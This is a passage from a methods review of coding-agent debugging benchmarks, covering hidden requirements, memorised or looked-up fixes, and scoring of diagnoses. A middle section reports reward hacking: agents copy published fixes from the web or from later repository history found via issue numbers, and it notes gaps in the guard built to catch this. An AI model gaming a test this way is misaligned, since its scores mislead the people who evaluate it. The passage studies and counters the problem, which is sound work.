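*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied how well agents fill gaps in a report, using 163 tasks from Python and Java projects, 113 of them bug fixes. The researchers listed the requirements that mattered for each solution but that the original request left implicit, an average of 4.53 per task.

One example is a bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. When it imports a tab-separated file, it removes spaces from the beginning and end of each value, even if the user has turned this option off. The fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files. This requirement is unstated, but an agent could reasonably infer it because the report describes the problem only in tab-separated files.

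Zhou and colleagues ran three agent programs with six models each, twice per task. The average pass rate was 31.5%. For each failure, they used a language model to compare the record of the run with the list of requirements and a reference plan, and to identify where the agent first went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement, which was the most common problem for most combinations. The language model's results matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failures.

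Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering implicit requirements is the main bottleneck. However, they compiled their lists of requirements with the help of the developers' fix, the discussion of it and the tests. Reviewers confirmed that each requirement had evidence, but the evidence could come from the fix, which the agent never sees. Some of these failures may therefore be due to underspecified tasks.

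Agents can probably recover at least some of the requirements. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model in both agent programs, missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. If the information had been completely unavailable, the choice of program should have made little difference. However, the verdicts may also depend on how much of its reasoning each program records.

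A designer who makes such a list could record where a solver can find each item in the report or the original code. If an item is in neither, the designer has to add it to the report or remove the tests that check it.

### Stating a requirement apart from the symptom

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 303 injected bugs in 75 Python projects. One file describes the visible failure without revealing its cause. A separate file states a requirement that any acceptable fix must also meet, without saying how to meet it.

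In one task, a program silently accepts data types that it can't export. According to the bug report, the program should raise an error, and the message must contain the name of the unsupported type. From this, the agent learns exactly what a test will check, but not which function accepts the bad data or how to change it.

The requirements come from maintainers' review comments on real changes. Each task has separate tests for the bug and the requirement. It also has two sample fixes, one that repairs the bug but violates the requirement and one that satisfies both. The first shows that the requirement demands more than fixing the bug, and the second shows that an agent can meet both demands. The researchers also rejected requirements that prescribed a particular implementation and tests that enforced something unstated.

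They ran four models on every task, once with the requirement and once without it. The hidden tests were the same both times.

| Model | Fixed the bug, requirement omitted | Fixed the bug, requirement given | Met both, requirement omitted | Met both, requirement given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
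| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

Stating the requirement raised the share of tasks on which each model met both demands, with a gain of 11.5 points for GPT-5.5. But all four models fixed the bug itself less often, some slightly and others substantially. He et al. suggest that the extra demand complicates the repair and may steer an agent away from a simple fix that would have worked. Each model had only one attempt per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

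Models can violate a requirement even when it is clearly stated. When the models were given the requirement, they fixed the bug in 644 runs, but 221 of those fixes violated it. A designer can fairly count these as failures because the agent was told what it had to do.

The runs in which the requirement was unstated are harder to judge. GPT-5.5 met the requirement in 54.6% of those in which it fixed the bug, so a good programmer would meet many of the requirements without being told. Others may have been impossible to infer, because He and colleagues usually took a requirement from one project's reviews and applied it to a bug in a different project, whose code might contain no sign of it.

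Separate files would also suit the invoice task. The symptom file could contain the cleaned report, and the requirement file could read "The tax report for a month must include the same orders as that month's invoices." That requirement would make the hidden test of the tax report fair. It hints that the two features are connected but doesn't reveal that the tax report is wrong or that both use `period_end`.

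### How much to tell the agent

Designers disagree about how fully to spell out requirements. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, favors short instructions. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at a computer's command line, and argues that many people mistakenly write tasks like prompts, repeating and emphasizing things to help the agent succeed. A benchmark task should instead state the desired end result once, as if to an experienced engineer, and leave the steps to the agent.

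Short instructions still need to be complete. Bercovich wants them specific enough that "meeting them implies passing the tests." The argument for keeping them short is that each extra word could introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. OpenAI's example of the missing space supports this, since a vaguer prompt with a more tolerant test would have been fairer.

Some software has more requirements than a short report can state. Bercovich would then have the tests check results instead of details. That works for the Pyreverse diagram, but not for the rule about phone orders. That rule is a real requirement that the customer cares about, so even a short report needs a sentence stating it.

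Bercovich also describes two ways to find hidden requirements. One is to check that the reference solution runs commands that reveal the fault before repairing it, because a solution that jumps straight to the answer may rely on something only the task's writer knows. For the invoice bug, the reference solution should create the invoice, notice the missing order and print the cutoff. If no command could reveal the rule about phone orders, the report would have to state it.

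The other check is to run an agent about five times and see what the failures have in common. If every attempt corrects `period_end` and then fails the same midnight test, the report is probably at fault. If the attempts fail in different places without finding the function, the bug may just be hard. This advice comes from experience with one benchmark, not from an experiment, and Bercovich admits to stronger views on brevity than most of the benchmark's reviewers.

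However, complete instructions may remove a skill worth measuring. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, jonathanpgabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git. The result passed some simple tests, but it let users record and modify files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous. The instructions hadn't forbidden this, so a test for it would have been unfair. Adding the rule would have made the test fair, but if a designer does this for every side effect and unusual case, the task mostly measures whether an agent can follow instructions.

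The post recommends leaving out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer. An engineer who needs a warning about every danger isn't much use, and a benchmark that always includes such warnings may overstate how useful agents are in practice. A newer model, GPT-5.2-codex, still allowed access to outside files in 75% of runs, though the number of runs was small.

The weak point is the claim that the requirement is "obvious". One reader replied that a sensible developer might leave this protection out of a minimal first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. They also suspected that ordinary underspecification was a bigger problem in existing benchmarks. If experienced developers disagree about whether a requirement is obvious, a failed test could mean only that the agent made a different reasonable choice.

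The objection is also weaker for debugging tasks than for building a program from scratch, because an agent that has read exactly what the software should do still has to find the cause of the bug. The invoice report can state the rule for midnight orders and require the tax report to agree, and the agent will still have to trace the missing order to `period_end`.

A designer who also wants to measure judgment could leave out some requirements and score them separately, as He and colleagues did in half of their runs. Several developers should first try the task without the requirement, to check that people do infer it. For rules that nobody could infer, such as the one about phone orders, the designer could give the agent someone to ask. Zhou and colleagues' Dialogue SWE-Bench removes important details from SWE-bench Verified reports and lets the agent recover them by questioning a simulated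 user. This tests whether the agent notices that something is missing. The simulated user must be given only the requirements, because otherwise the agent could ask it for the cause.

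## Fixes recalled from training or looked up

An agent may fix a bug without debugging it, even if the bug report states every requirement and reveals nothing about the cause. Most benchmark bugs come from public projects whose developers have already published the fix. The model may have learned that fix in training, or the agent may find it on the web or in the project files during the test.

A model can also fill gaps in an underspecified report with details recalled from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the report didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

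### The closed-book test

A closed-book test checks what a model can answer from the report alone:

1. The designer gives the model the report and the project's name, but no code, tools or internet access.
2. The model names the faulty file or function, or describes the fix.
3. The designer compares the answer with the reference fix. Answers vary, so it helps to ask several times.
4. The designer repeats the test on similar bugs that the model is less likely to have seen, or gives the model the code and asks again.

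The last step matters because a score of 60% means little without something to compare it with.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. Each model had to name one file, and the answer counted as correct if the reference fix changed that file.

| Source of the reports | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
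| SWE-bench Verified | 60% to 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57% to 71% |
| Newer issues from three SWE-bench projects | 50% to 68% |
| Two popular projects outside SWE-bench (pandas and PyTorch) | All below 53% |

Some reports contain the answer. Liang and colleagues used simple rules to find reports with a file path or an import statement, which is a line of Python that names the module it loads. The rules flagged 135 of the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified and 26 of the 158 from pandas and PyTorch. The 76% figure includes such reports. Without them, models still did best on SWE-bench Verified and much worse on the outside projects, so explicit paths don't explain the gap. However, the remaining reports may still contain function or class names, which can also point to a file.

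The outside projects may also have been harder because their issues were old. Liang and colleagues took the earliest issues they could find from pandas and PyTorch, so a model that has learned where a file is today could fail because the file was somewhere else when the issue was reported.

Accuracy stayed fairly high on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests that the models had learned how those projects were organized, whether or not they had memorized particular fixes. A second experiment tested for memorization of exact code by deleting the functions that a fix had changed and having models rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. Up to 35.0% of the five-token sequences in a model's answers matched the developers' code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.3% on newer issues from the same projects. This is better evidence of memorized code, but the models may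 not have memorized the fixes themselves, because a fix often leaves most of a function unchanged.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) gave two Claude Sonnet models either the issue alone or the issue and a list of the project's files, but never the code, so that they had too little information to find the fault by reasoning. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one file that the fix changed. BeetleBox and SWE-rebench are other collections of bugs from public projects.

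| Source of the issues | Issue only | Issue and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox, five Python projects | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize a stricter measure, which requires the model to name every changed file. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for 65% of SWE-bench Verified and 12.2% of BeetleBox. But naming every file is harder when a fix changes more of them, and BeetleBox's drop from 43.0% on the looser measure to 12.2% on the stricter one suggests that its fixes often change several files. The looser measure is therefore a fairer way to compare the two benchmarks.

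Even on that measure, the model did much better on SWE-bench Verified when given only the issue. When it also had the file list, the gap narrowed, and the model did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified may therefore have come from knowing the file names. Prathifkumar and colleagues say the task should be "logically impossible to solve", but the model named a correct file for at least a third of the issues in every collection, so some reports clearly allow a good guess.

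Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's closed-book answers with its answers when it had the code. Their benchmark, *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, has 120 public bugs in distributed systems, and agents must locate the faulty code instead of repairing it. For this comparison, they excluded 54 reports that contained the exact name of a faulty file or function. GPT-5.4 tried each of the other 66 bugs three times with the code and three times without it.

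| What GPT-5.4 received | Share of faulty files named | Share of faulty functions named |
|---|---|---|
| Report and issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Report without the issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Project name and issue number only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Report and code | 76.0% | 46.7% |

If the model had memorized these issues by number, the number should have helped, but it didn't. Access to the code more than doubled the share of functions named, which is good evidence that reading the code helped a lot, although 21.1% without any code is substantial. Jiang and colleagues note that some reports still named classes or subsystems that narrowed the search.

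### What a high closed-book score can mean

If a model correctly names `period_end` after reading the cleaned invoice report without the code, it may remember the fix, or the report may still contain a clue that the designer missed. The model may also have made a sound inference, because the missing order is from the last day of the month and programmers often give date functions names like that. Such guesses are easier in a project with strict naming conventions. For example, a complaint about which usernames Django accepts suggests a file called `validators.py`.

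The designer can check whether a report reveals the answer by repeating the closed-book test with the original report and each cleaned version. If deleting a sentence sharply lowers the score, that sentence probably revealed part of the answer. If developers who have never seen the project score as well as the model, memory isn't needed to explain the model's score.

To test whether a model remembers a fix, the designer can ask it for details it couldn't infer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed lines of a Django fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had seen the fixes, so another model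 checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

A low closed-book score doesn't rule out memorization, because a model might reproduce a memorized fix only when given the surrounding code.

### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with web access may be able to look up a fix instead of recalling it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models. A language model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix, without being told which runs had passed.

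Jain reports that in 57% of all 731 runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9% of the 731 runs, it found the fix in the project's history, which included changes made after the bug was reported. Among successful runs only, the agent retrieved the fix in 63%.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked the web, except for downloads of software packages. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Runs with a retrieved fix had contributed about 55 points to the original score (63% of 87.1), so the 14-point drop suggests the agent could have fixed most of those bugs without retrieving the fixes. Some of the drop may also come from blocking ordinary documentation.

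The effect of lookup varies between models and setups. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's test. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), it lost 6.9 points on the same benchmark when the researchers removed only the later history. The agents' instructions may explain some of this difference, since Cursor found that a model tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. A designer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting the loss measured in another study.

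A bug report can make the fix easier to look up. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes tasks whose reports included pull request numbers, which agents could use to find the fix in the repository's later history. When that history was removed, the scores of the eight models tested stayed the same or fell, by at most 8.0 points. DDBench's word scan helps prevent such leaks by flagging issue and pull request numbers.

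In their early runs, Jiang and colleagues also found agents looking for later fixes. The project folder names contained the original issue numbers, so the agents knew what to search for. The researchers removed all later changes and renamed the folders. They also added a check that searches each run's visible reasoning, commands and command output for the issue number. They discarded and reran any flagged attempt.

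For GPT-5.4, the guard flagged 102 of 360 attempts before the cleanup and 4 of 360 afterward. In some of the 102, the agent may have displayed the number without searching for it, since 1,007 of the matches before the cleanup were in command output and only 16 were in the agent's own commands. The guard would miss an agent that searched for the symptom in ordinary words, or a model that remembered the fix without mentioning the number.

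### Comparing passing changes with the original fix

If an agent remembers or looks up a fix, its change should often resemble the original. Yan and colleagues compared 204 passing changes from DDBench with the developers' fixes. Forty-four shared no line with the developers' fix, and five others could not be fully analyzed. The table covers the remaining 155.

| Relation to the original fix | Number of changes |
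|---|---|
| Contains the whole fix | 5 |
| Equivalent logic, but not identical | 38 |
| Contains only part of the fix | 10 |
| Overlaps partially | 90 |
| No overlap in structure | 12 |

The researchers then read the records of the runs behind the 53 closest matches (the first three groups). Of these matches, 47 came from six bugs that have few natural fixes, so agents working independently would probably write similar code. Agents also did no better on older bugs or more popular projects, though they might have if they had memorized the fixes. Yan and colleagues found no strong evidence of memorization but couldn't rule it out.

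This caution is justified because, as *BenchChecker* points out, similarity can mislead in both directions. A model can work out the same fix from the report, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. The invoice bug could easily cause a false alarm, since almost any correct fix makes `period_end` return 1 February.

The method in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) has a similar weakness. It runs the model in several separate sessions and treats identical solutions as a sign of memory, because it assumes that real reasoning produces varied answers. But a bug with only one natural fix would produce identical answers even if the model reasoned its way to them.

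*BenchChecker* estimates whether a model has seen a fix, rather than comparing answers. It tests whether the model can complete distinctive pieces of a project's code. Success suggests that the project was in the model's training data. The method also checks whether the fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. On medium-difficulty tasks, excluding bugs that met both conditions lowered the pass rates of the top ten submissions by more than 20% of their original values. The drop shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which the paper attributes to better general ability. A model can have seen a fix without using it, so these figures are only indirect evidence of recall.

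### Remedies and their costs

Removing later history is the easiest remedy, and there is little reason not to do it. Unlike DDBench, Cursor also deletes earlier history, which is simple but removes something real developers use.

The designer must also check the rest of the environment. In one of Cursor's examples, the agent couldn't reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing program, because the test machine had a newer version with the bug already fixed. The agent realized that a fix existed and began searching for it.

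Blocking the web prevents an agent from looking up the fix online, but it also blocks documentation and any pages that the report links to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this drawback because it treats leaks as the more serious risk. A designer can reduce the loss of information by copying the useful parts of linked pages into the report, after checking them for leaks. DDBench instead allows web access for documentation, and its instructions prohibit searching for the issue or the fix. This is more realistic, but it works only if the agent obeys.

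None of these measures removes what a model has already learned. Rewriting the report doesn't do much either. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), experts write new task descriptions, but the original code changes remain public. When Chen, Yang and colleagues reworded the SWE-bench Verified reports in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), two models scored the same as before and a third lost 2.0 points.

Changing the names in the code had a larger effect, lowering the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Chen and colleagues replaced the project's own file, class and function names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and translated the agent's commands back to the original names. When they combined this with rewritten reports, reordered code and reworked functions, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%.

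Unfamiliar names could make the code harder to understand even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, the researchers applied all the changes to 110 bugs reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model passed 17.27% (19 bugs) with and without the changes, which supports the idea that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity. But the same proportional drop here would have been only four or five bugs, so chance could have hidden a real effect.

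Disguising code also makes runs more expensive. GPT-5.4-mini read about three and a half times as much text on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified. Rewriting the code itself is risky too, because a function's behavior can depend on code elsewhere in the project. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested 14 kinds of rewrite on three projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before, though tests can't cover every behavior.

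Using recent bugs is a more direct solution, because a model can't have learned a fix published after its training ended. However, later models may have been trained on those fixes, so the designer has to keep collecting new bugs. This makes scores hard to compare over time, and each new set may be small. The September 2025 set in Prathifkumar and colleagues' study had only 50 issues. Recent fixes are also on the web, so the designer still has to prevent the agent from looking them up.

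Keeping code private protects against both recalled and looked-up fixes. OpenAI recommends privately written tests but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources, and Cursor prefers its own private benchmark for similar reasons. But outsiders can't check private bug reports for leaks or private tests for hidden requirements. A designer could let independent reviewers inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

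Injected bugs are easy to create and have no published fix. In a public project, however, a model may reproduce the original code from its training data, or an agent may find it in an earlier commit or an installed copy of the program. Injecting bugs into private code avoids this, although the bugs may still be less realistic than those developers introduce by accident.

A designer can also use closed-book tests to identify suspicious tasks, then report the score with and without them. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7 by excluding SWE-bench problems that showed signs of memorization from its headline results. Excluding every task that a model answers correctly without the code would go too far. It would also remove bugs that a good programmer could locate from the symptoms, leaving a harder and less typical set.

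## Judging whether an agent investigated or guessed

An agent that can't recall or look up a fix may still guess one, and a lucky guess passes the scoring tests just as a sound repair does. A designer can learn more by asking the agent where the fault is and how it causes the symptom, then scoring that diagnosis separately from the code change. In the invoice task, an agent can pass a test of the January total just by adding a day inside the invoice code, but its diagnosis would probably name the wrong function.

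### Scoring a diagnosis against labeled code

Jiang and colleagues score only the diagnosis. For each of the 120 bugs in DISTDEBUG-BENCH, the agent gets the original incident report, any attached logs or stack traces, and the code from before the fix. It returns a list of code blocks, each identified by file, function and line range, and explains how they cause the failure. The agent doesn't repair anything, so the designers need no failing test and can include bugs that are hard to reproduce.

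To make the answer key, three people independently studied each fix and marked the smallest blocks of old code that contained the fault. They left out tests, cleanup and extra safeguards, then settled their disagreements. The key has 219 blocks with a median length of four lines. About 46% of the bugs need more than one block, and 24% involve more than one file.

This is slow work. Automatic filters selected 99 candidates from 4,789 ZooKeeper issues, people inspected 50 of them, and 18 entered the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model pick the blocks for 12 bugs using each bug's fix, but it found only 54.5% of the blocks that people had marked.

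They score each diagnosis in two ways:

- Coverage is the number of labeled blocks that the diagnosis reaches, divided by the number of labeled blocks.
- Precision is the number of blocks in the diagnosis that match the key, divided by the number of blocks in the diagnosis.

Suppose the billing program had a second copy of the faulty date code in a function for quarterly bills, so the key contained two blocks. An agent names `period_end`, the code that adds up the invoice, and the code that rounds amounts. It has found one of the two blocks in the key, so its coverage is 50%, and one of the three blocks it named is correct, so its precision is 33%. An agent that named every function in the program would have perfect coverage but very low precision, so a designer should report both measures.

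### How well agents find the faulty code

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models with mini-swe-agent and also tested two of those models with two other agent programs. They ran each combination on every bug three times. The table shows some of the mini-swe-agent results. A bug counts as unstable if block coverage differed by more than 20 percentage points between attempts.

| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Blocks per diagnosis | Unstable bugs (of 120) |
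|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 3.3 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 3.6 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 2.3 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 1.4 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 1.8 | 33 |

The top two models are too close to rank because the 95% confidence interval for each is about ±7 points. Both found the right file more often than the right block, and about half of the blocks they named were wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash named fewer blocks and was right about them more often, but it missed about half of the labeled ones.

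Results depended heavily on what the report contained. Among reports without a usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra's block coverage was 94.8% on the 16 that named a faulty method (a function that belongs to a class) and 65.6% on the 42 that named no faulty method, file or class. Another seven reports named none of the faulty code and had a stack trace that began in a different component. On those seven, 12 of the 17 combinations of model and agent program scored below 40%.

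The 94.8% and 65.6% figures come from different bugs, and the bugs whose reports name a method may be simpler, so the 29-point difference doesn't measure the effect of adding a method's name. In addition, 37 of the 120 reports contained earlier analysis or an explanation of the cause, so an agent could score well on some bugs by repeating what it had read.

### Correct explanations that score zero

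A low score can also be misleading, because a diagnosis may explain the failure correctly but blame a different part of the code from the answer key. Jiang and colleagues audited 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that had reached no labeled block, without showing the assessors the scores. Nine had the wrong hypothesis, five were superficial or incomplete, and two lacked a decisive step. The other four explained the whole failure but blamed different code from the key. In one, the agent blamed a particular version of a check called `Op.check` for a crash, while the key marked the broader function `processRequest`.

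Four out of 20 is a substantial share, but the audit covered only zero scores from one model. For a wider estimate, two language models reviewed 92 diagnoses with incomplete coverage from all 17 combinations. Given the developers' fix, they judged whether each missed block was a real miss. Both reviewers judged the diagnosis correct for 4.5% of the missed blocks, and counting those would raise average coverage by 2.3 points. GPT-6 Astra, on its own judgment, accepted 16.3%, which would raise average coverage by 7.2 points. The scoring rule therefore seems to lower agents' scores by a few points, though the exact number depends on the reviewer.

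When experts agree that the blame is debatable, a designer can reduce this problem by accepting several locations. Scoring the explanation separately also helps. Jiang and colleagues check whether the written explanation mentions the labeled functions, even if the list of blocks omits them. GPT-6 Astra's explanations mentioned 83.3% of them.

A small pilot also tested whether a diagnosis with high coverage helps with the repair. It used six bugs for which GPT-5.4 had produced both a good and a bad diagnosis. A repair agent received the good diagnosis, the bad one, or none. The table shows how often the agent edited the right code in 18 attempts per condition.

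| Diagnosis supplied | Edited a labeled file | Edited a labeled block | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | $2.02 |
| Low coverage | 6 | 0 | $1.54 |
| High coverage | 11 | 9 | $1.34 |

Good diagnoses led the agent to the faulty code more often and made its attempts cheaper. The pilot doesn't show how many more bugs the agent fixed, because the researchers recorded where it made changes but not whether they worked. Six bugs are also too few for a precise estimate.

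### Where agents looked first

Jiang and colleagues used run records to study how agents reached their answers. They call a run a late recovery if the agent's final diagnosis includes neither of the first two source files it opened. This happened in 26 of 124 runs (21.0%), and in only 9 of the 80 successful ones. They conclude that agents suffer from tunnel vision, settling early on a plausible explanation and rarely looking beyond it.

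In one ZooKeeper bug, servers held different data after electing a new leader. The bug report focuses on the election, so in many runs the agent searched only the folder with the election code. The fault was elsewhere, in a shutdown function that kept old data in memory across a restart. An agent could give a coherent explanation based on the election code without ever opening the file containing the fault.

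The 21.0% figure is weaker evidence than this example. An agent that searches well may open the right file first and have nothing to recover from. The counts also imply that 17 of the 44 unsuccessful runs (39%) were late recoveries, compared with 11% of the successful ones. In those 17 runs, the agent moved on but still gave a wrong answer. Tunnel vision could explain at most the other 27 failures, and in some of those the agent may have had the right file but the wrong lines. The agents also had instructions to avoid long tests, which removed one way of discovering a mistake.

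Small differences early in a run could change the diagnosis. On another ZooKeeper bug, Hunyuan3 searched the same logs in two runs. In one, it searched for messages about the election, followed them to the code that manages connections, and reached no labeled block. In the other, it searched for "Exception" and found the faulty function. GPT-5.5 fully covered 16 bugs in at least one attempt but not in all three, so a single attempt would have been a misleading measure of what it could do on those bugs.

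### Scoring the path from cause to symptom

Naming the right code doesn't show that the agent understood how the fault caused the symptom. Several recent benchmarks also score the agent's explanation of how this happened. Most of them concern microservices, which are small programs that together provide an online service. When one fails, errors can spread to others, and the agent has to trace them back to the original failure using logs, performance figures and records of requests.

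*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the whole route a fault takes. It uses deliberately injected faults, so the researchers can start from the known cause and verify each effect in turn until they reach the symptom. Across 500 cases and 11 models, agents named at least one correct faulty service 76.0% of the time, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path only 61.5% of the time. So in roughly one in five cases where an agent named a correct service, it had no sound account of how the failure spread. Agents named exactly the right set of causes only 20.7% of the time.

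*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 5,000 runs. The best combination of agent and model, ThinkDepth.ai running Claude Sonnet 4.6, named a correct service in 90.0% of cases. Lu and colleagues also scored how well the links between services in each agent's account matched the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines coverage and precision. Even in its successful runs, the best combination averaged only 0.67.

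An agent could reach a correct path partly by guessing. The agents in this study reported their path at the end, and nothing required them to have checked each link. An agent that knows how such services usually call each other could fill in the missing steps plausibly. A designer should therefore also check what the agent looked at. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) does this for 400 cases by scoring whether the agent's reasoning covers the key evidence, to separate sound reasoning from "keyword luck". *DataTrace* (2026) similarly scores the evidence and reasoning behind each answer in its work on faulty data.

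The same approach would suit the invoice bug. The path from cause to symptom has four steps: `period_end` returns a date one day early, the invoice code selects orders before that date, the order from 31 January drops out, and the total is 10.00 short. The designer could give credit for each step, but only if the run's record contains evidence for it. Evidence for the first step might be a command that printed the value of `period_end`, or the code that the agent read before working out the value.

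### Signs of investigation in the record of a run

A designer who hasn't labeled any causal paths can still look for signs of investigation in the agent's actions, though each of these signs can mislead.

An agent that reproduces the failure has seen the symptom and can check whether an edit removes it. But it may reproduce the failure as a routine step before applying a fix that it remembers or found in the report. If the bug depends on timing, the lack of a reproduction is weak evidence that the agent guessed, since a careful engineer might diagnose such a bug by reading the code. Jiang and colleagues also saw agents give up on testing because they tried to recreate a whole incident when a small check of one function would have been enough.

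The number of steps an agent takes before its first edit is hard to interpret. An expert may recognize a common bug at once, and a model that has seen thousands of date errors might do the same with `period_end`. A long search, meanwhile, may be aimless. In Lu and colleagues' study, the agents that worked step by step used more rounds when they failed than when they succeeded; Claude Code averaged 62.7 rounds in failed runs and 51.3 in successful ones. Bruno and colleagues report that 820 of their 3,068 failed runs ended because the agent had used all 75 permitted steps.

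The count also depends on the report, because agents in DDBench started editing sooner when they had logs and notes. Some early edits are part of the investigation, as when an agent tests an idea by adding a line to print the cutoff date.

A check that could refute the agent's hypothesis is better evidence of investigation than one that could not. In the invoice bug, an agent might suspect either an early cutoff or a time-zone error. Entering an order at 00:30 on 31 January would distinguish them, because only the early cutoff would drop it. Rerunning the January invoice would not, because both errors would produce the wrong total. A reviewer can ask whether the agent's explanations predicted different results for the checks it ran, and whether the agent changed its mind when a result went against it.

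Agents sometimes keep an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence. Lu and colleagues examined 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai and found this in 28.0% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34.6% of those with a Qwen model. They then added instructions to audit the investigation and reconcile the answer with the evidence before submitting it. On 400 other incidents, these instructions alone raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.6%, which suggests that checking helps somewhat. But since designers can get an agent to check its answer by telling it to, this behavior can't be used to compare agents with different instructions.

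The record may lack a check that could have refuted the agent's diagnosis even when the agent didn't guess. If the code contains a plainly reversed comparison, there may be no serious alternative to rule out. The agent may also have done the check in reasoning that the record doesn't include.

Passing tests of related behavior, such as the tax report, is evidence that the agent repaired the shared cause and not only the reported symptom. It is little evidence of how the agent found the cause, since a remembered fix or a lucky guess could pass the same tests. An agent could also diagnose the bug correctly, then fail a related test because of an unrelated mistake in its edit.

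*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) combines many signs into one automatic score. It labels each step of a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping, then compares the run with other passing runs on the same task and penalizes repeated failed attempts and disorderly work. Of 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to be what the paper calls Lucky Passes. In 42 of these the agent reached a fix through repeated, poorly organized attempts, in 41 it made a partial fix that passed the tests, and in 19 it made a short change without checking it.

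The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs to 23.2% of GPT-4.1's, so agents can pass by working in very different ways. But Sahoo and colleagues classified 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid but unusual solutions, which were not luck in the ordinary sense. The score may also miss passes that involved no diagnosis, because an agent that reads the fix in the bug report can still open the file, make the change and run the tests in an orderly way.

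### Two agents with the same score

No sign within a single run shows conclusively whether an agent investigated or guessed, so it helps to change the bug report and compare the results. Suppose agents A and B each try 100 tasks twice, once with reports that contain clues to the cause and once with reports that describe only the symptoms.

| Agent | Passes with clues | Passes with symptoms only | Drop in points |
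|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 35 |

A benchmark whose reports contained clues would rank agents A and B as equal. When the reports give only symptoms, A passes nearly twice as many tasks as B. If both versions of the reports state the same requirements, B's score probably depends much more on the clues than A's does.

The drop measures how much an agent needs the clues, not how much it uses them. Agent A may follow the hint whenever there is one and investigate only when there isn't. A small drop also doesn't prove that an agent investigated, because one that had memorized the fixes would do well with either report.

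You also can't tell from the gap which passes depended on a clue. B passed 70 tasks with clues and 35 without. If all 35 were among the 70, B lost 35 passes when the clues were removed. But B might have passed some tasks only without the clues, as happened with the misleading disk measurement in the Kvrocks bug. At the other extreme, B would have passed only five tasks both ways and lost 65 passes. So B lost between 50% and 93% of its passes without the clues, and A lost between 14% and 57%. These ranges overlap, even though B's total fell much more than A's.

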